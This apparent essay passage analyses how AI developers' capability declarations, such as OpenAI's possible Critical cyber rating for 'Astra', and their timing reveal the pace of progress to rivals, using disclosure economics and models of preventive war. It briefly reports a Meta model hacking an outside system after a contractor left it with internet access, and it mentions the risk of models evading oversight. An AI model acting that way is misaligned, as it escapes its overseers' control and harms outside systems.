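Outsiders also disagree about how firmly the companies hold to their rules. A forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared in May 2025, on the day a *TIME* article revealed the ASL-3 decision. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained. The dispute matters to a receiver because a rating's value depends on whether people with time and independence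 vouch for it.

A rival's declaration can also change what a company's own label commits it to. OpenAI's framework lets it weaken its safeguard requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, it announces the change publicly, and its own safeguards remain stricter than the other developer's. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause.

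### What the law requires and what governments were told

Some of this reporting stopped being voluntary in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Both require developers to publish or summarize their safety frameworks, report on the risks of the models they release, and notify the authorities of serious incidents. OpenAI reviews its European reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and updates them if it has reason to think that its reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold.

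OpenAI's legal framework has its own scale, with three tiers for cyberattacks, and the second and third are substantively the same as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The legal framework counts harm as severe starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework is about harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI also writes in the legal framework that it has treated models as crossing a line when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, so the middle band now appears in a document that regulators rely on.

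These duties apply mainly to released models. OpenAI's legal framework covers internal use only in some cases, such as the risk that a model evades oversight. In August, Astra was still unreleased, and its possible Critical rating did not count as a release or an incident. The law thus requires developers to publish a report at launch, but generally not to announce that an unreleased model has crossed a risk threshold.

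Legal penalties might still make declarations more credible. California's act forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that invented test results could therefore be fined, but one that sincerely said it "could not rule out" a capability would not be, even if the model turned out to be weak. The fine is also small for a company of OpenAI's size. The European Commission has been able to impose much larger fines since August 2026, up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

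The US government learned of Astra's delay because OpenAI chose to tell it, a White House official told Axios. That same week, the administration had briefed some companies on a framework for testing models before release. After the briefing, the companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take, or who would see their models. The framework did not define terms such as "national risk", and in September the White House had still not published it.

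Without a published standard, a developer cannot know which threshold the government cares about. It may report against its own scale and find that officials wanted something else, or hold back results because it doesn't know who will see them. A published threshold would also make it look routine to say only that a model is above it, and in Titova and Zhang's model a vague proof has to look routine.

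The reaction in Congress focused more on control than on disclosure. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reported on 10 August that lawmakers, alarmed by security incidents at several companies, were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. In one incident, a Meta model hacked an outside system after a testing contractor mistakenly left it with internet access.

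OpenAI has asked for more outside scrutiny. In the 18 August briefing, Pachocki called for tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to agree on common transparency rules and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. Such rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors and would shift some of the responsibility for rating models away from the companies that sell them.

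## What the dates of successive declarations reveal about the pace of progress

Even when a developer's capability labels are broad, the dates of its announcements can reveal how fast it is progressing. Suppose a developer announces as soon as it crosses each of three capability levels, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and it crosses them in January, July and October. In January, a rival learns that the developer has reached 0.4. In July, the rival learns that the developer gained 0.2 in six months, and in October that it gained the next 0.2 in half that time.

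Prompt announcements also make each label more precise. If a rival hears "at least 0.6" at an arbitrary moment, the system could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1. If the sender always announces on the day the system crosses the threshold, the rival knows that the system is at almost exactly 0.6 that day, and becomes uncertain again only as the system moves further into the band.

### How a rival turns dates into a rate

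Real progress is less regular than this, so the rival has to allow for chance. Suppose crossings happen at random, at an average rate that the rival does not know. Statisticians often describe this kind of uncertainty with a gamma distribution, which has two settings that work like a record of past experience. A shape of 2 and a time of 12 months give the rival the estimate it would have if it had seen two crossings in a year. It then adds each new crossing to the first number and each month that passes to the second. After n crossings in t months, its estimate is

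(2 + n) / (12 + t) crossings per month.

If the number of crossings so far is a and the record covers b months, the chance of at least one more crossing in the next six months is 1 − [b/(b + 6)]^a.

| What the rival has seen | Record | Estimated pace | Chance of a crossing in the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 in 12 months | One every 6 months | 56% |
| Six months of silence | 2 in 18 months | One every 9 months | 44% |
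| A crossing after three months | 3 in 15 months | One every 5 months | 64% |

The rival also learns from silence, but only if it expects the sender to announce every crossing. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the sender has stopped announcing, six months of silence change its estimate only from one crossing every 6 months to one every 6.7 months.

It is much harder to detect a change in the pace of progress than to estimate the pace itself. If a developer crosses thresholds at random and at a constant average rate, one of two successive gaps will be at least twice as long as the other two-thirds of the time. The drop from six months to three in the opening example would therefore be weak evidence of acceleration, unless the rival had other reasons to think that the sender's progress was steady.

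### Six months from High to a possible Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026. Six months later, on 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. A rival that started with the record in the table would now have three crossings in 18 months, which is still one every six months. It would have learned that Astra was strong, but it would be only a little more certain of OpenAI's pace. A rival that had expected one crossing a year (two in 24 months) would now estimate one every ten months (three in 30).

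Another 27 days passed between the August notice and the model's release on 3 September. This interval reflects more than technical progress, because OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The end date is also imprecise. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the release came in phases and was at first limited to businesses. A competitor planning its own launch might still find the interval useful. In 2025, OpenAI also released its first model rated High in biology about a month after warning that such models were coming. But its November 2025 forecast of a High cyber rating took more than two months to come true, so a rival could not count on a month's notice.

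OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, giving competitors another date from which they could estimate when its next model would arrive. OpenAI did not say which version of Astra the run would produce.

### What can spoil the inference

A rival can work out from the dates of two labels how long the developer took to cross the band between them, but not how wide that band is. OpenAI defines High and Critical in words, and nobody has measured the distance between them on a common scale. Six months could therefore mean fast progress across a wide band or slow progress across a narrow one. The rival also cannot compare this interval with one in biology, where the definitions describe different abilities.

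A declaration also comes some time after the crossing. In August the last part of this lag was short, because OpenAI had run the evaluations "over the past few days" and reached its conclusion the night before. But Astra had crossed the threshold at some unknown point in its development, before those tests. A constant lag cancels out when the rival subtracts one date from the other. But if the lag varies between zero and three months, a measured gap of six months could reflect a true gap of three to nine months.

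Caution creates the same kind of error in the opposite direction, since a developer may say it "cannot rule out" a level before its model reaches it. The February and August declarations, six months apart, were both of this kind, so they are at least comparable. A rival that counted instead to 1 September, when OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, would get almost seven months, but it would be comparing a precautionary declaration with a firm conclusion. Even so, if the February declaration was three months early and the August one was one month early, the true gap was only four months.

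Changes to the scale are harder to correct for. When a developer changes its tests between two declarations, as OpenAI did before it rated Astra, a rival cannot tell how much of the gap between the declarations comes from the models and how much from the tests.

### What public test results already show

Much about the pace of AI progress is already public, so the dates of declarations leak only information that isn't already available. Epoch AI, for example, combines many benchmarks into a single index, so anyone can plot the scores of released models against their release dates. A rival that read Epoch's June review of Claude Mythos Preview knew two months before OpenAI's notice that leading models were quickly getting better at exploiting software flaws.

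Suppose the rival has already seen years of public results equivalent to 20 crossings in 120 months, again one every six months. A crossing after three months now moves its estimate only to one every 5.9 months, and six months without a declaration move it only to one every 6.3. This rival learns very little about the industry's general pace from the dates of a few declarations.

Declaration dates can reveal more than outside testing about one developer's unreleased models, because outside groups usually cannot test a model until they have access. The August notice came 27 days before competitors could start measuring the declared ability themselves. A declaration can also cover an ability that ordinary customers cannot test, as when a developer blocks its model from writing exploits. The dates reveal the most about a state's secret programme, since no public index tracks its systems and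 a rival may have little other evidence.

### Why the date may reflect strategy

So far we have assumed that the sender announces each crossing when it happens, or after a delay that wasn't strategic. A sender that chooses when to announce can make the dates misleading. In *Endogenous information flows and the clustering of announcements*, Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer study a firm that may have learned something about its own value, while outsiders wait for related public news, such as news about market conditions. As in Dye's model, a firm with a poor result can pretend it has learned nothing.

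A firm cannot take back a disclosure, so disclosing early means giving up the option to stay silent. If later public news is good, investors might value a silent firm more highly than its own result would justify. Acharya explains that firms therefore wait longer than they would if no news were coming, and sometimes all of them stay silent until it arrives. Bad news can make firms disclose immediately. Suppose outsiders credit a silent developer with a capability of 0.41, so one at 0.35 says nothing. If a public report then shows that progress has slowed across the industry, and outsiders lower their estimate to 0.30, the developer at 0.35 gains by disclosing. Others in the same position will disclose at the same time.

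Good news does not set off a burst of announcements as bad news can. The firms with the best results have already disclosed, and good news raises others' estimate of the firms that stay silent, which gives those firms less reason to disclose. The clustering therefore depends on firms having had the chance to disclose before the news. A rival that estimated the pace of progress by counting announcements could mistake a slowdown for a speedup, because a burst of announcements may follow bad news.

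If OpenAI's account of its evaluations is right, it had little room to delay its August notice strategically, because it had the result for only a few days before publishing it. The timing can look strategic because the notice came soon after the break-in at Hugging Face had damaged the company's reputation for safety, and OpenAI could still have chosen when to run the tests.

A developer may also gain by waiting even when no outside news is coming. *Not only what but also when* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) finds that investors interpret a later disclosure more favorably, even though the time at which the manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value. In an earlier draft of the model, a manager may learn up to two results over two periods and may publish either, both or neither. If the manager has published only one by the end, investors have to guess whether there is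 a second and how bad it is.

Guttman and colleagues show that investors can think more highly of a manager who publishes a result late than of one who publishes the same result early. Suppose a manager may have two results and publishes only one, in the second period. If he had already known the other result in the first period, and it had been fairly good, he would have published it then. Investors can therefore rule out some managers who are hiding a mediocre result. Those managers would have been below the average of everyone still under consideration, so ruling them out raises investors' estimate. Similarly, an AI developer with test results in biology and cybersecurity could earn a better reputation by publishing one of them late. A rival would then be mistaken to take the late date as a sign of slow progress.

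Frequent announcements can also come from a conflict of interest rather than fast progress. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys such models, including one by Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov in which a firm sells a medical device that may be unsafe and a regulator can recall it. Both want an unsafe device off the market, but the firm wants to wait longer before giving up on the device. The firm can run further tests and must publish whatever it learns.

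If the firm and the regulator disagree only slightly, the firm puts off its main test and then reveals everything at once. If they disagree strongly, it waits until the regulator is about to order a recall, then releases information in small amounts, each just enough to prevent the recall. On average, the regulator does no better with these releases than without them. An AI developer that wanted to postpone restrictions might also publish a long series of small updates, so a rival should not infer a rapid series of advances from them.

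*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) considers more generally how information can affect both when a receiver acts and what it does. In one case, where the possible levels form a continuous range, the sender does best to withhold extreme levels and gradually widen the range it discloses. A rival watching such a sender would see disclosures become more common even if the sender's capability had not changed.

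### When silence keeps a rival calm

A sender can also use the timing of announcements to postpone a rival's response. The idea comes from *Beeps* (Ely, 2017), in which a researcher stops work to check her email whenever she thinks it likely enough that a message has arrived. If her computer beeps for each new message, the beeps interrupt her, but she can work undisturbed until she hears one.

Suppose we replace the researcher with a rival that will start a crash programme once it is more than 50 percent sure that the sender has crossed a certain threshold. The sender crosses it at a random time, after 12 months on average.

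| What the sender does | When the rival starts its programme, on average |
|---|---|
| Never announces the crossing | After 8.3 months |
| Announces it at once | After 12 months |
| Announces it 8.3 months late | After 20.3 months |

If the sender never announces anything, the rival's suspicion reaches 50 percent after 8.3 months (12 times the natural logarithm of 2), and it acts whether or not the sender has crossed the line. If the sender announces a crossing immediately, silence means there has been none, so the rival waits until one happens. If the sender delays the announcement by 8.3 months, silence means only that it had not crossed the line 8.3 months earlier. The chance that it has crossed since then is exactly 50 percent, which is not quite enough to make the rival act. Ely shows that this delay is the best policy for a sender who wants to postpone the response as long as possible.

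The policy depends on the rival trusting the sender. Once the sender has crossed the threshold, it would rather not announce it at all, and a rival that suspects this will not be reassured by silence. A rival with good spies may also discover the crossing during the delay, which would give it reason to doubt every later silence.

### How much time a rival thinks it has left

An estimate of pace matters most to a rival that might use force before the sender becomes too strong. Suppose the sender has just crossed 0.6, and the rival fears what it could do at 0.9. If past dates suggest progress of 0.2 every six months, the rival has nine months left. If they suggest 0.2 every three months, it has four and a half. A rival that would strike with less than six months left would wait in the first case and attack in the second, although the sender announced the same level in both.

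*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this decision for nuclear weapons. One state works through two stages of a weapons programme while another watches and sometimes learns which stage it has reached. If the shift in power would harm the observer more than a war would, the observer attacks when it learns that the programme is in its second stage. It holds off if it learns that the programme is still in the first. When it learns nothing, its suspicion grows, and after enough periods without information it attacks on suspicion alone.

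Silence suggested slow progress in the gamma example because the rival expected the sender to announce each crossing. Here the observer relies on its spies, and the programme continues whether or not they find anything, so a longer silence suggests more progress. Suppose the programme has a 20 percent chance of completing its first stage in each period and a 10 percent chance of completing its second. Under Bas and Coe's formula, the observer would put the chance that the programme has reached the second stage at 18 percent after one silent period, 43 percent after three and 59 percent after five. An attack after three silent periods would therefore probably hit a programme still in its first stage.

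These figures assume that everyone would notice a finished weapon at once. A state could probably keep a finished AI system hidden, in which case the observer could not rule out that the programme was already complete. The observer's suspicion would then rise faster, to 49 percent after three silent periods and 67 percent after five.

The historical record gives the model some support. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* reports that preventive attacks occurred in about 6 percent of cases in which observers thought a programme was less than four years from success, and in 1.9 percent of the others. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely in the first group. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarize the finding as showing that the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the fact that a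 state is arming. Attacks are rare, however, so the first comparison rests on few events. For most programmes, Bas and Coe also had to use American intelligence estimates as a proxy for what other possible attackers believed.

More information can either reduce or increase the chance of war in this model. An observer that learns more often which stage the programme has reached will generally wait longer and make fewer mistaken attacks, but it will also catch more programmes that are close to success. Suppose the observer attacks only on proof, and the second stage again has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the observer has a 10 percent chance of learning the stage in each period, the outcome is war 47 percent of the time and a nuclear weapon otherwise. With a 30 percent chance of learning the stage, the outcome is war 73 percent of the time.

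A sender might even want its rival to know that it is close to success. In later work, Bas and Coe find that states are most likely to reach a deal to stop a nuclear programme when it is rudimentary or when the other side believes it is nearly finished. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early offer and continue its programme. Dates that show rapid progress would help such a state bargain, but disclosing them would be risky because the threat of immediate conflict is what enforces a late deal.

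All of this applies to AI only if the rival believes that crossing a particular threshold would shift power sharply, and that it could still stop the sender by attacking. A nuclear programme has a clear end point, but AI developers keep releasing better models, so a rival might never find waiting intolerable, or might find it intolerable at each new threshold.

### Fixed dates, batches and random delays

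A sender that wants to reveal less about its pace could report only on fixed dates, say every six months. In the gamma example, the rival's estimate of the average rate depends only on the number of crossings and the months elapsed, so on each reporting day it is the same as if the rival knew the precise dates. The rival does lose the timing within each period, which could show a recent acceleration or connect a crossing with some other event.

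Fixed dates also keep the sender from timing an announcement for effect, and they give the rival no reason to infer anything from the time between reports. A regular report that no new line has been crossed could also prevent a mistaken attack, because in Bas and Coe's model each proof that the programme is still in its first stage returns the observer's suspicion to zero. But the rival would need some reason to believe such a report, and the sender would find it hard to prove that it lacks a capability.

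Developers could reveal less by batching their declarations. A developer could report that it had crossed two new thresholds in the past six months without saying whether they were in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. This would be of little use to defenders, who prepare quite differently for a model that can hack than for one that helps to make pathogens. Several developers could also publish a joint total, which would show how fast the group was moving but not who was in front. This would require competitors to give their results to a common body, and each could still subtract its own crossings from the total to work out how many the others had made.

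The sender could instead wait a random time before each announcement. If the delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to six months, its standard deviation is 6/√12, or about 1.7 months. Each gap between announcements is affected by two such delays, one at either end, so the noise in the gap is √2 times as large, or about 2.4 months. A true gap of six months could easily look like four months or eight.

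Random delay hides the average pace less well as declarations accumulate, because a delay that lengthens one gap shortens the next. Over five gaps, only the first and last delays affect the total, and the noise in the average gap falls to about half a month. Random delay is better at hiding a change of pace. The difference between two successive gaps has noise of about 4.2 months, more than enough to hide the drop from six months to three in the opening example. If crossings already happen at random times, the delay adds little to the rival's uncertainty.

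A constant delay leaves every gap between declarations unchanged, so the rival can still calculate the sender's speed, but all of the rival's information is out of date. A sender that cares most about its current lead might therefore prefer a constant delay, and one that wants to hide an acceleration might prefer a random one. In a long relationship, the sender can also reward the receiver by shortening the delay. *Dynamic Information Provision* (Ball, 2023) finds that a sender who can commit in advance, and whose receiver keeps taking actions that affect them both, does best to report with a delay that shrinks over time and eventually disappears. Even a receiver that knows the current state has something to lose, because the sender can threaten to conceal what happens next. In principle, one country could offer fresher reports in exchange for another's restraint.

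Delaying a declaration shortens the warning it gives. A random delay of up to six months averages three months, as does the wait for a fixed reporting date. With either, the first notice about Astra would have come after the model's release about 85 percent of the time, because the actual notice preceded the release by only 27 days. Hospitals and software makers would then have had no public warning before customers gained access. Delay would also weaken any agreement to slow down together, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

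A developer can avoid part of this problem by telling regulators and the most exposed defenders immediately and the public later, as Charnock and colleagues suggest for models used internally. The more people it tells, the more likely the news is to reach a rival early. A state trying to win a concession from a rival cannot separate its audiences this way, because delaying a declaration to hide its pace from the rival also delays the signal meant to persuade that rival.
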